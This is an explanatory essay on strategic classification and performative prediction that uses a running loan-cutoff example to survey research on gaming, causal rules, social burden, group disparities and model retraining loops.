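Economists had studied a similar problem long before. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee with several tasks, some easier for the employer to measure than others. Factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces of worse quality, or wear out the machines. If schools pay teachers based on test scores, teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

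In the model, the employee's cost depends on total effort, so a reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The employer chooses the pay scheme that maximises

value of the work − cost of effort − cost of the risk the employee bears

The last term arises because measurements are noisy and employees dislike pay that depends on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer has good measures of some tasks and employees respond strongly to bonuses. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it for the employee's attention.

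Kleinberg and Raghavan's rules always reward some feature, which excludes a fixed wage. This makes sense for a teacher who has to give grades, but a designer who can choose not to score people should consider that option. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job. One teacher could teach basic skills and be paid by results, while another teaches higher-level thinking for a fixed wage, so the bonus doesn't draw attention away from higher-level thinking.

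Some measures discourage desirable behaviour. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's concern about a risk-assessment tool for child welfare that counts a family's past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing. Families who know this may avoid help they need. Use of public services may well predict risk in past data, but a rule that counts it can leave children worse off.

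### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

The teacher in the classroom example has to know that studying improves learning and cheating doesn't. That seems obvious, but in other cases it is harder to tell which behaviour leads to improvement. Miller and colleagues cite a field study suggesting that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, though one might expect it to.

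They also prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that produce improvement must be able to work out causes. Such a person would have a procedure that takes past data and the effort needed to change each feature, then either returns a rule that makes people better on average or reports that none exists. Suppose the data cover open-source contributions and engineering skill, and applicants can change their contributions without effort but cannot change anything else. If contributions cause skill, some rule will raise skill, and the procedure must return one. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions cannot affect skill, so the procedure must report that no such rule exists. The result therefore shows which variable causes the other. Given a diagram that shows which variables are directly linked but not the direction of cause, the procedure can be used once per link to find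 every direction.

Past data alone generally cannot show which way these arrows point, so no procedure that uses only past data and costs can solve the design problem in general, however much data it has.

The proof assumes that wherever an arrow links a cause to an effect, some change to the cause would raise the effect's average. This holds in a large class of models. It fails if, for example, contributing to open-source projects raises some engineers' skill and lowers others' by the same amount, so that contributions affect skill but no rule can raise the average.

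Good incentives are still possible despite this result. Miller and colleagues say their results are "not hardness results per se", because causal inference is often feasible. A lender could pay for budgeting courses for a random half of its rejected applicants and see whether they became more likely to repay. It could also learn by changing its own rule. Podimata describes work by Shavit and colleagues on linear models, in which the decision-maker tries different rules and sees how people's outcomes change. Each new rule then acts as an experiment, providing information that the imagined procedure did not have.

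Under this result, a rule can still improve people even if its designer doesn't understand the causes. A lender may reward income for bad reasons and still happen to make its applicants more reliable. The proof is about a method that works across many problems, including ones with artificial costs, so we can infer little from it about how hard any single case is.

Several earlier papers assume that a change costs a person something only if it makes them better qualified, and that it costs more the better qualified it makes them. Miller and colleagues show that writing down such a cost function requires causal knowledge. If raising a feature slightly has a cost, that feature must be a cause of the outcome, so a designer who specifies these costs has already decided what the causes are.

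### What a lender should do if the points are real

The lender's best cut-off changes if the points applicants add make them better borrowers. In the table below, applicants can still add up to ten points each, and anyone whose real quality reaches 60 repays.

| Published cut-off | Mistakes if added points are fake | Mistakes if added points are real | Good loans if added points are real |
|---|---|---|---|
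| 55 | 15 | 15 | 41 |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 51 |
| 65 | 5 | 0 | 46 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| 75 | 5 | 5 | 36 |

With real points, every cut-off from 60 to 70 sorts people perfectly. The lender would still prefer 60 because it produces ten more good loans than 70, but a lender that counts only mistakes would have no reason to choose one over the other.

People's ability to improve also makes it safer for a lender to be strict when it is unsure where the true line lies. Suppose the highest score among past defaulters was 57 and the lowest among repayers was 64. If scores are fixed, a cut-off of 64 might reject good applicants in the gap. If applicants can improve, those in the gap improve to 64 and repay, so the lender makes no mistakes wherever in the gap the true line is. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) concludes more generally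 that people's ability to improve favours more conservative rules. It also finds that learning a good rule when people can improve can be easier than ordinary learning, but can also be harder than learning when people only game the rule.

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, study the more realistic case where a higher score makes repayment more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They assume that the chance of a good outcome rises with a weighted sum of the features, and that each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit to change. They also assume that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same when people change their features, so someone who moves from 55 to 65 becomes as likely to repay as people who were already at 65.

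Under these assumptions, the best cut-off for a single score lies between the naive one, which ignores people's responses, and the gaming-proof one, which treats every response as gaming. The gaming-proof rule provably never makes more errors than the naive one. Under the naive rule, everybody who moves lands exactly on the line, where the chance of repaying is one half, so the lender is wrong about half of them. The gaming-proof rule rejects these people, and because their original chance of repaying was below one half, it is wrong about at most half of them. The people it accepts have had to raise their scores further, so they are at least as likely to repay as before. A lender that doesn't know whether added points are real therefore makes no more mistakes, and possibly fewer, by assuming that they are fake, though it may approve fewer people who would have improved.

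Shrivastava and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on four real datasets and one artificial one, and simulated how people would respond. HELOC contains applications for credit secured on a home, and Adult and ACS Income contain census data. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions after the simulated responses.

| Dataset | Ignores responses | Expects gaming | Expects improvement |
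|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 62.4 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| HELOC | 38.9 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| Law School | 5.3 | 30.1 | 4.7 |
| ACS Income | 40.6 | 19.5 | 6.4 |
| Artificial | 36.6 | 21.1 | 6.3 |

On ACS Income, 2,310 of the 2,640 people who responded to the classifier that expected improvement ended up with a good outcome they had not had before, compared with 1,330 of 4,091 for the classifier that ignored responses. The Law School results don't fit the theorem, because the classifier that expected gaming did much worse than the one that ignored responses. The theorem compares the best possible rules, and a trained classifier may be some way from the best, especially on data so imbalanced that the researchers had to reweight the classes.

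The simulation also used an estimate of how features and outcomes were related in the original data to determine whether people improved. This assumes that the features cause the outcomes, which Miller and colleagues showed cannot in general be established from past data. The table therefore shows how much a lender gains by taking improvement into account if the improvement is real.

### Rules that use only causes

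Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal from non-causal features in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. In their loan example, income causes repayment, while education predicts repayment only because both reflect the applicant's social background, which the lender cannot see. They ask when a rule that uses only the causal features is best.

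Suppose the lender's score now measures income alone. Some applicants have relatives who would help them through a bad month, and they repay if they score at least 50. Everyone else needs 65. The lender doesn't know who has such relatives, so no cut-off can correctly sort people between 50 and 64 at their current incomes. But if applicants can really raise their income by up to 15 points, a cut-off of 65 sorts everyone correctly. Those who start at 50 or more can reach 65 and will then repay with or without help. Those who start below 50 can't reach 65, and they are bad risks even if they have relatives who would help.

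Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that more of each causal feature never hurts, that the outcome depends only on the causal features and the hidden factor, and that enough improvement makes the outcome good whatever the hidden factor is. If people are also willing to change enough, some rule based only on causal features makes no mistakes, and it still makes none if they become willing to change more. In the example, someone at 45 who can add 20 points also reaches 65 and repays. The cut-off of 70 in the gaming model, by contrast, began to let in bad risks as soon as applicants could add more points than the lender expected. If applicants can add only ten points, however, the cut-off of 65 wrongly rejects people from 50 to 54 who have helpful relatives.

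In simulations with one causal and one non-causal feature, the best rule gave the non-causal feature less weight the more people were willing to change, and eventually ignored it. Góis and colleagues then tested rules on people who were willing to change more than the rules had been designed for. Rules that used only the causal feature stayed accurate, while those that used both made more errors.

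Applicants may also benefit from a lender that anticipates their responses. Such a lender approves fewer of them, which makes them worse off if they care only about getting the loan. But a person who gets a mortgage by gaming the rule and then defaults may lose their home. Góis and colleagues show that applicants as a group can do better with the stricter lender if defaulting is harmful enough, in some cases even when that harm is smaller than the value of the loan.

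### Do causal rules predict worse?

The main objection to using only causal features is that a lender gives up useful information. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using real data for 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education. They trained models in one setting and tested them both there and in another. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate in both settings than models restricted to causal features. The causal models also did not lose less accuracy when moved to the new setting.

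Nastl and Hardt's results for new settings may not hold for a population that is trying to get past the rule, because the people in these datasets had no reason to change their features in response to the models. A non-causal feature such as education may be similarly correlated with repayment in two regions, yet stop being correlated with it once applicants learn that a certificate will get them a loan.

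Góis and colleagues' second theorem makes the trade-off precise for outcomes that are partly random. They split a model's loss after people respond into three parts: randomness that no model can predict, information the model lacks, and error from relying on a relation that people's responses have changed. The best model that uses only causal features has none of the third, because changing a cause doesn't alter how it affects the outcome. Its loss from missing information is at most the entropy of the hidden factor, a measure of how uncertain that factor is. For a yes-or-no factor equally likely either way, that limit is one bit per prediction. A model that uses every feature lacks less information, but its error from changed relations has no upper limit.

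The better choice therefore depends on how much people can and will change the non-causal features. If they hardly respond, the lender should follow Nastl and Hardt's results and use every feature. If a non-causal feature is easy to fake and the loan is valuable, a model that relies on it may fail badly. In cases between these two, a lender can sensibly keep non-causal features that are hard to change, such as the age of an applicant's oldest account, and drop those that people can buy.

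Nastl and Hardt's evidence comes from real outcomes, whereas the case for causal rules rests on theorems and simulated responses. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) concedes that this literature is still far from applicable in real social settings. Podimata, writing two years later, says researchers still need to find a concrete domain where they can deploy causal rules and compare them with ordinary robust ones.

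## Who pays when rules are hardened against gaming

If the points applicants add to their scores don't make them more likely to repay, a cut-off of 70 separates the lender's good applicants from the bad ones perfectly. But the ten good applicants who start between 60 and 69 have to spend a total of 55 to reach it, even though they were already good risks. The one at 60 spends as much as the loan is worth to them, so they gain nothing from being a good risk.

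### Social burden

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, propose a way to measure this expense:

social burden = the least a qualified person would have to spend to get accepted, averaged over all qualified people

The measure counts this cost whether or not the person would incur it, so it doesn't depend on people responding optimally. It leaves out unqualified people because a loan they can't repay may harm them. The table shows the social burden in the lender example.

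| Published cut-off | Mistakes | Total cost for qualified applicants to reach it | Social burden (total ÷ 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 15 | 0.37 |
| 70 | 0 | 55 | 1.34 |
| 75 | 5 | 120 | 2.93 |
| 80 | 10 | 210 | 5.12 |

Between cut-offs of 60 and 70, the lender can become more accurate only by increasing the burden on qualified applicants. Above 70, it loses accuracy and the burden keeps rising. Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever larger increases in a person's chance of a good outcome take more effort or money, and lowering that chance takes none. As with separable costs, any classifier then works like a single cut-off, in this case on the chance of a good outcome, and raising the cut-off makes it harder to reach for everyone below it.

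The institution therefore has to choose a cut-off between the naive one and the strictest useful one. Milli and colleagues give the example of an organisation that uses machine learning to distribute disaster aid. People in need may find it very hard to change the features the model uses, which is a reason for a low cut-off. But aid that goes to people who game the rule is not available to others, which is a reason for a higher one.

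They also suggest looking at Nash equilibria, which here are cut-offs the lender would have no reason to change after seeing how applicants responded. At 65, eleven applicants show a score of exactly 65, and six of them will repay, so the lender is right to keep approving that score. At 64, only five of the eleven would repay, and the lender would want to reject them. Every cut-off from 65 to 70 is an equilibrium, and 65 imposes about a quarter of the burden that 70 does.

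Qualified applicants spend the most when gaming is cheap, if the lender always chooses its most accurate cut-off. If a point costs 0.5, that cut-off is 80 and qualified applicants spend 105 in total. If a point costs 2, the cut-off is 65 and they spend 30. Making a score harder to fake therefore helps qualified applicants as well as the lender.

### When one group pays more per point

Suppose a second group of 101 applicants, group B, has the same scores and the same true line at 60. Raising a score by one point costs them 2 instead of 1, perhaps because they have less spare money or time. A loan is still worth 10, so it is worth raising their scores by at most five points. With the cut-off at 70, group B's good applicants from 65 to 69 pay twice as much to reach it as group A applicants with the same scores, and those from 60 to 64 don't get a loan.

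Milli and colleagues call the difference between two groups' social burdens the social gap. If qualified people in both groups have the same features, and group B pays *κ* times as much for any change, then

social gap = (*κ* − 1) × social burden on group A

In the lender example, *κ* is 2, so the gap at 70 is 1.34, and any increase in the burden on group A widens the gap by the same amount.

A gap can also arise when raising a score by a given amount is equally hard for both groups, if the qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues imagine an employer that counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful applicants who are not native speakers, who must then raise their scores by more than careful native speakers to reach the same cut-off.

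Milli and colleagues looked for this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, with records of who later defaulted. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. The researchers then assumed that each extra point takes a fixed amount of money or effort, and calculated the social gap at every cut-off. The gap widened as the cut-off rose, and widened faster if they also assumed that Black borrowers needed more money or effort per point. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the amounts per point are assumptions, so the size of the gap in dollars or effort remains unknown.

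The result also depends on how harm is measured. If the measure is qualified people's net benefit instead of their burden, group B still does worse, but the gap doesn't have to grow as the cut-off rises.

### One cut-off for two groups

A lender could sort everyone correctly with cut-offs of 70 for group A and 65 for group B. But lenders can rarely set different cut-offs by group, especially if the groups are defined by a legally protected attribute such as race. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study an institution that has to use one rule for both groups in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. The table shows what happens in the lender example.

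| Published cut-off | Group A: bad loans | Group A: good applicants rejected | Group B: bad loans | Group B: good applicants rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 65 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 67 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 75 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

A sensible lender chooses a cut-off from 65 to 70. Its only mistakes are then to accept unqualified applicants from group A and to reject qualified applicants from group B. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever costs are never lower for group B than for group A, however the institution weighs the two kinds of mistake. They extend the result to rules that add up several features, provided each feature has a fixed cost per unit. Two people with the same score may have started from different ones, so the institution here cannot reach the accuracy that Hardt and colleagues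 showed was possible, even when costs are separable.

In the lender example, every cut-off from 65 to 70 produces five mistakes, so the lender has no reason to prefer one over another. That changes if some points cost more than others. Hu and colleagues consider two groups of equal size with evenly spread scores, where group A always pays a fixed fraction of what group B pays for the same points. If points become more expensive higher up the scale, the institution makes the fewest mistakes with the cut-off that suits group A, and good applicants in group B lose out. If points become cheaper higher up, the institution makes the fewest mistakes with the cut-off that suits group B.

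### How a subsidy can hurt the people it is for

Since the mistakes come from unequal costs, the lender might pay part of group B's costs. Suppose it uses a cut-off of 65 and loses 20 on every mistake. If it pays half of group B's costs, each point costs both groups 1, and a cut-off of 70 sorts everyone correctly. The subsidy costs the lender 55 and prevents five mistakes that would have cost it 100, so the lender adopts it.

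| Group B applicant's score | Pays at cut-off 65, no subsidy | Pays at cut-off 70, lender covers half |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 62 | 6 | 8 |
| 64 | 2 | 6 |
| 67 | 0 | 3 |
| 70 or more | 0 | 0 |

Only the lender gains. Group B's total spending rises from 30 to 55, with no benefit to anyone in the group. In group A, applicants from 55 to 59 no longer get loans, and those from 60 to 69 spend 55 instead of 15.

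Hu and colleagues call this result paradoxical and prove that it can happen when the institution chooses both the subsidy and the cut-off to suit itself. In their main example, scores run from 0 to 1, and applicants are qualified from 0.4 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Without a subsidy, the institution sets a cut-off of about 0.40, which passes all the qualified applicants in group B and none of the unqualified ones. With a subsidy, it pays 44% of group B's costs of raising their scores and moves the cut-off to about 0.55. Qualified applicants in group B whose scores start between 0.30 and 0.35 now fail, and those who still pay to reach the cut-off spend more than before, even with the subsidy.

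The theorem proves only that such cases exist, and the outcome depends on where the cut-off starts. If the lender had been using a cut-off of 70 all along, the same subsidy would let in group B's five rejected good applicants, halve the costs of those from 65 to 69 and leave group A unaffected. The harm can also be tiny, as in another of the paper's examples, where the subsidy covers 0.6% of group B's costs and the cut-off moves from 0.550 to 0.552.

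A subsidy therefore does harm when the institution raises the cut-off in response by enough to outweigh the help. Hu and colleagues suggest that a conscientious institution can avoid this by classifying people as it did before, which for the lender would mean keeping the cut-off at 65. Good applicants in group B would then spend 15 instead of 30, but bad risks with scores from 55 to 59 would also use the subsidy to qualify. The lender would pay 55 and make ten mistakes instead of five, so it is unlikely to offer the subsidy unless it cares about the applicants or someone requires it to.

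Everyone might prefer scores that could not be changed. The lender could then use a cut-off of 60 and make no mistakes. Group B's applicants would spend nothing. Group A would lose five undeserved loans but would save slightly more than those loans were worth to it. Hu and colleagues show that the same can happen in their model.

These results assume that added points are fake, which is why the lender wants a higher cut-off when points become cheaper. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) considers a subsidy that lowers the cost of recourse (the steps a rejected person can take to earn approval) but not the cost of manipulation. As the subsidy grows, both groups' costs fall towards zero, and so does the difference between them. Once the subsidy is large enough, the gap between the groups' rates of recourse also narrows. If group B's points are real and the cut-off is 60, covering half the cost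 lets applicants who score 50 to 54 become good borrowers too, and the lender has no reason to raise the cut-off. A lender that wants to help should therefore subsidise things like training that leads to steadier work, not anything that only lifts the score.

Training a classifier to narrow the gap between groups can also produce a wider gap than an ordinary classifier would, once people respond to it. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this result, which comes from Estornell and colleagues and is called fairness reversal. It could happen, for example, if a lender gave less weight to income, where the groups differ, and more to the number of accounts, which the richer group can increase more easily. The paper also claims that hiding such fairness rules always means fewer qualified people get accepted, but the proof wrongly counts some disadvantaged applicants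 as rejected although they aimed above their own cut-off and would have passed.

### When one group knows less about the rule

Groups with equal costs can still do unequally well if they have different information. Suppose raising a score by one point costs both groups 1, and the lender has just raised its cut-off from 60 to 70. Group A has heard about the change, but people in group B rely on what friends told them when the cut-off was 60. Group B's good applicants scoring from 60 to 69 therefore do nothing and get rejected. Those scoring from 50 to 59 spend 55 in total on points that don't get them a loan. The out-of-date information shuts out ten good applicants, twice as many as the higher cost did.

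Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, study two groups whose members work out a hidden scoring rule from their peers' features and scores. A group can learn only about features that vary among its members. If all of someone's friends opened their first bank account at the same age, their scores won't show how much that age matters. People in the model don't spend effort on features they know nothing about. Unlike in the lender example, the changes people make can improve their true quality, and the designer chooses the rule that produces the most improvement across both groups.

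When groups can learn about different features of a rule, a designer who wants the most total improvement can end up rewarding features out of proportion to their importance. Suppose three features contribute to quality with weights 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can learn about the first and third, and the other about the second and third. A rule with the true weights produces a total improvement of 1.11, but a rule that weights all three equally produces 1.15, because the third feature, though it matters least, is the only one that both groups can respond to.

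The rule that is best overall can even lower one group's quality. In one example, only the second of two features affects quality. The best rule gives the first feature a negative weight because this encourages one group to raise the second. The other group can learn only about the first feature, so it lowers that feature. In that group the two features move together, so the second also falls, and quality falls with it.

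Bechavod and colleagues show that unequal knowledge of a rule can't by itself make a group worse. If changing is harder for one group than the other by a fixed multiple, neither gets worse, though one may improve much more. They ran simulations on credit card data from Taiwan and American census data, dividing people by characteristics such as age and education and assuming that change was equally hard for each group. Every group improved, but the gap in improvement ranged from 0.05 between education groups in the Taiwanese data to 0.66 between people from Western countries and everyone else in the census data. The researchers inferred what each group could know from how its members' features varied, and did not ask anyone what they believed about a real rule.

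Applicants can also copy their peers. In the simulations in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026), applicants imitate approved people who resemble them, and those who can't see any do nothing. The paper assumes this behaviour and does not compare groups, but if real applicants behave this way, a group with few past approvals will have few examples to follow.

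## Retraining on people who have already adapted

So far the lender has chosen its cut-off by working out in advance how applicants would respond. Many institutions instead put a model into use, collect new data, refit it and repeat, which is the usual remedy when a model's accuracy slips. If the model has changed how people behave, each new version learns from behaviour that the previous version caused.

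### A lender that retrains

Suppose the lender starts with a cut-off of 60 and doesn't realise that applicants can buy points. In each round, 101 new applicants arrive with the same original scores as the previous group. They know the current cut-off and can buy up to ten points without becoming better risks. The lender looks at the scores they submitted and at who turned out to be a good risk, including people it rejected, who may have borrowed elsewhere. It then moves to the cut-off that would have made the fewest mistakes on those records.

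When the cut-off is 60, the scores people submit make 61 look like the best cut-off (see the section on gaming). The lender therefore moves the cut-off to 61, and the next applicants pay to raise their scores to 61.

| Round | Cut-off | Good risks among the 11 people at the cut-off | Mistakes the lender expects | Mistakes it makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 61 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
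| 3 | 62 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 63 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 64 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 65 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The lender stops at a cut-off of 65. Six of the eleven people at that score now repay, so raising the cut-off to 66 would seem to turn away six good applicants to avoid five bad loans. This is also the first round in which the lender makes as many mistakes as it expected.

The best cut-off is still 70, but the lender cannot tell this from its records, which show the scores people submit when the cut-off is 65. Applied to those scores, a cut-off of 70 would reject ten good applicants, six who scored 65 and four who scored 66 to 69. The lender's calculation treats the scores as fixed, but if the lender announced a cut-off of 70, all ten would buy the extra points and get their loans, and the five bad risks would give up.

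The result depends on what the lender does when several cut-offs fit equally well. When the cut-off is 65, nobody submits a score from 55 to 64, so every cut-off from 55 to 65 sorts the records the same way. The example assumes that the lender keeps its current cut-off. A lender that always took the lowest tied cut-off would drop to 55, find that everyone scoring from 55 to 59 was a bad risk, go back to 60 and climb to 65 again. It would repeat this cycle every seven rounds.

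The final cutoff also depends on where the lender starts. A lender that starts with a cutoff anywhere from 65 to 70 keeps it, because these are the equilibria that Milli and colleagues' approach identified. One that starts at 80 finds that it is rejecting good applicants with scores from 60 to 69, lowers its cutoff to 60, and then raises it to 65 like the first lender.

### Stable and optimal models

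Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the study of performative prediction in a paper of that name, which gives a general account of such loops. In their notation, a function *D*, the distribution map, takes a model *θ* to the population data *D*(*θ*) that result from deploying it. For the lender, *D*(60) is the population with eleven people at 60 and nobody from 50 to 59. Strategic classification is the special case in which people's best responses determine the map, but the framework also covers other ways a prediction can change the data. The basic version assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data.

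To judge a model, they use its performative risk:

performative risk of *θ* = average loss of *θ* on *D*(*θ*)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on *D*(*θ*), the data that *θ* itself produces. The institution can check stability by comparing all models on the same data, but to check optimality it has to compare each model on the data that model would produce. Cut-offs of 65 and 70 are both stable, but only 70 is optimal.

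The paper illustrates the gap with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics fits a lender with two types of customer. If the lender forecasts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, 70% of type A and 30% of type B repay. A better forecast brings a lower interest rate, which makes repayment easier. For every percentage point that the forecast rises above 50, the chance of repayment rises by a tenth of a point, and it falls in the same way below 50. The model has one adjustable number, *θ*. It forecasts ½ + *θ* for type A and ½ − *θ* for type B, while type A's actual chance of repaying is

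½ + 0.2 + 0.1*θ*

The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. Training on data from before the lender made forecasts gives *θ* = 0.2. Once the lender deploys that model, 72% of type A repay instead of the 70% it forecast. Retraining moves *θ* to 0.22, then 0.222, and *θ* settles at 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.2222, where the forecast matches the repayment rate.

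To find the optimal model, the lender has to account for the effect of *θ* on repayment as well as on the forecast. The average loss is then ¼ − 0.4*θ* + 0.8*θ*², which is lowest at *θ* = 0.25.

| Model | *θ* | Forecast for type A | Type A who repay | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

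The optimal model has the lowest loss even though its forecasts are wrong on average. Its exaggerated forecasts move the two types further apart, which makes each customer's outcome less random and lowers the loss by more than the error raises it. If a lender deployed this model and then retrained, *θ* would move away from the optimum, from 0.25 to 0.225 and then towards 0.222.

### When retraining settles down

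In the coin example, retraining converges quickly because forecasts have little effect on repayment. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove a general version with three quantities. The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can move when the model moves by one unit. They measure the distance between two populations by the least work it takes to turn one into the other, as if moving piles of earth. The smoothness *β* limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The strong convexity *γ* is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

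*ρ* = *εβ* ÷ *γ* < 1

If two lenders deploy models a distance *d* apart, their data differ by at most *εd*. This changes the slope of the loss, at any given model, by at most *βεd*. Since the loss curves by at least *γ*, the models they get by retraining are at most *βεd* ÷ *γ* apart, which is *ρd*. If *ρ* is below 1, every round of retraining brings the two models closer together. If one lender's model is already stable, retraining doesn't change it, so the other lender's model must approach it.

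The number of retraining rounds needed to get close to the stable model depends on *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to that model by a factor of about a thousand. If *ρ* is 0.99, the same reduction takes up to 688 rounds.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. Suppose a model is a number *θ* between −1 and 1, its loss is *yθ*, and the outcome *y* is a small positive multiple of *θ*. The only stable model is 0. The loss has no curvature, so the best fit always lies at one end of the range. If the current model is positive, the outcomes are positive and the best fit is −1. The outcomes then become negative and the best fit is 1. Retraining therefore jumps back and forth forever, however weakly people respond.

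The theorem also doesn't cover the lender in the running example, because a count of mistakes doesn't curve smoothly. Retraining still reaches a stable cut-off, but there are six stable cut-offs, and starting from 60 leads to the one with the most mistakes.

When the theorem's conditions hold, the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is also at most 2*Lε* ÷ *γ*, where *L* limits how much the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. So if people respond weakly, an institution loses little by simply retraining. Finding the optimum directly is harder because the performative risk can be concave, with its highest point in the middle, even when the loss itself is convex.

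### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Sometimes no stable model exists. In another example by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, the model makes one forecast *θ* for everybody. The outcome is 1 if *θ* is below one half and 0 otherwise. This could describe a school that gives all its pupils extra help if their forecast chance of graduating is below 50%, where the help always works and nobody graduates without it.

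If the school forecasts 0, it helps everyone and everyone graduates. Retraining on this result gives a forecast of 1, so the school stops helping and nobody graduates. Retraining again gives 0, and the forecasts keep alternating, each as wrong as it could be. No forecast is stable, although a forecast of one half is optimal, with a loss of ¼.

As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in the 1950s that a public forecast can come true even though it influences the outcome, if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. In a square with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, an unbroken curve from the left side to the right side must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. The school's rule breaks the curve at one half, so the curve jumps over the diagonal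 and no forecast comes true.

### What happens with real samples

The theory so far assumes the institution sees the whole population in each round. A real institution fits its model to a sample, so each version contains some error, which changes how people behave and affects the next sample. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to account for the errors that one round passes on to the next.

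For example, suppose each round adds random error of the same typical size to a single number and carries over nine tenths of the previous round's error. After many rounds, the typical error is about 2.3 times that of a single round. If a lender computed a 95% confidence interval from the latest sample alone, the interval would contain the stable value only about 61% of the time. Gao and colleagues also found that ordinary intervals often missed the stable point in their experiments, which included an AI system that learns which language model should answer a question.

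The people in the sample may also respond to a model's predictions differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a navigation company that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave as predicted, which makes the model look accurate, and then the wider population does the opposite. They prove limits on how large the resulting error can be. These limits loosen as the predictions change more people's behaviour, so an institution that uses a model to change a population learns less reliably about it. In their case study of German employment records, where a forecast of long unemployment can lead to a place on a training course, the limits loosened as the employment service assigned more people to training.

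### When people respond strongly

If *ρ* is above 1, retraining may not converge, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that other methods are also unlikely to find a stable model quickly in general. When the loss and the distribution map are smooth enough, a stable model always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete even when *ρ* can exceed 1 by only a small margin. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which researchers know no fast general method. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game is the best-known example.

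How far *ρ* can exceed 1 before the problem becomes hard depends on how close to stable the model has to be. Finding a model within 0.001 of stable, on the paper's scale, is PPAD-hard when *ρ* can be as high as 1.07, even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift in proportion to the model. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method that learns only by fitting models to the data that earlier models produced may need exponentially many rounds. If *ρ* exceeds 1 by much less, a fast method exists.

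These are worst-case results about models with many parameters. A lender with a single cut-off doesn't face this difficulty, because it can try every value. But the results show that no general method can make retraining safe for a large model that strongly influences people.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by having the institution draw a model at random from a collection. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the drawn models produce.

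The school that could not find a stable forecast can use such a mixture. If it randomly gives half of its pupils a forecast of 0.5 and the other half 0.49, the first half get no help and drop out, and the second half get help and graduate. The mixture's average loss is about 0.255. Given that half of these pupils graduated, the best single forecast for them is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore within about 0.005 of stable, and replacing 0.49 with 0.499 brings it closer. A mixture that draws 0 or 1 with equal chance, the two forecasts that retraining alternates between, is far from stable, because its loss is 1 and a single forecast of 0.5 would have had a loss of 0.25.

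Farina and Perdomo show that any no-regret learner reaches a stable mixture. A learner is no-regret if its total loss exceeds that of the best single model by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For the school, one such method is to forecast the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one. Starting from 0, its forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching one half.

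The proof relies on a no-regret learner's guarantee, which holds even if an opponent chooses the data after seeing the current model. People who respond to the model can't produce harder data than such an opponent could, so the guarantee covers them too. If the institution draws at random from all the models the learner has used in *T* rounds, its average loss is the learner's average loss. This exceeds the loss of any single model on the same data by at most the regret divided by *T*, which shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. The institution sees only a sample in each round, but the sampling errors are unbiased, so they average out over many rounds.

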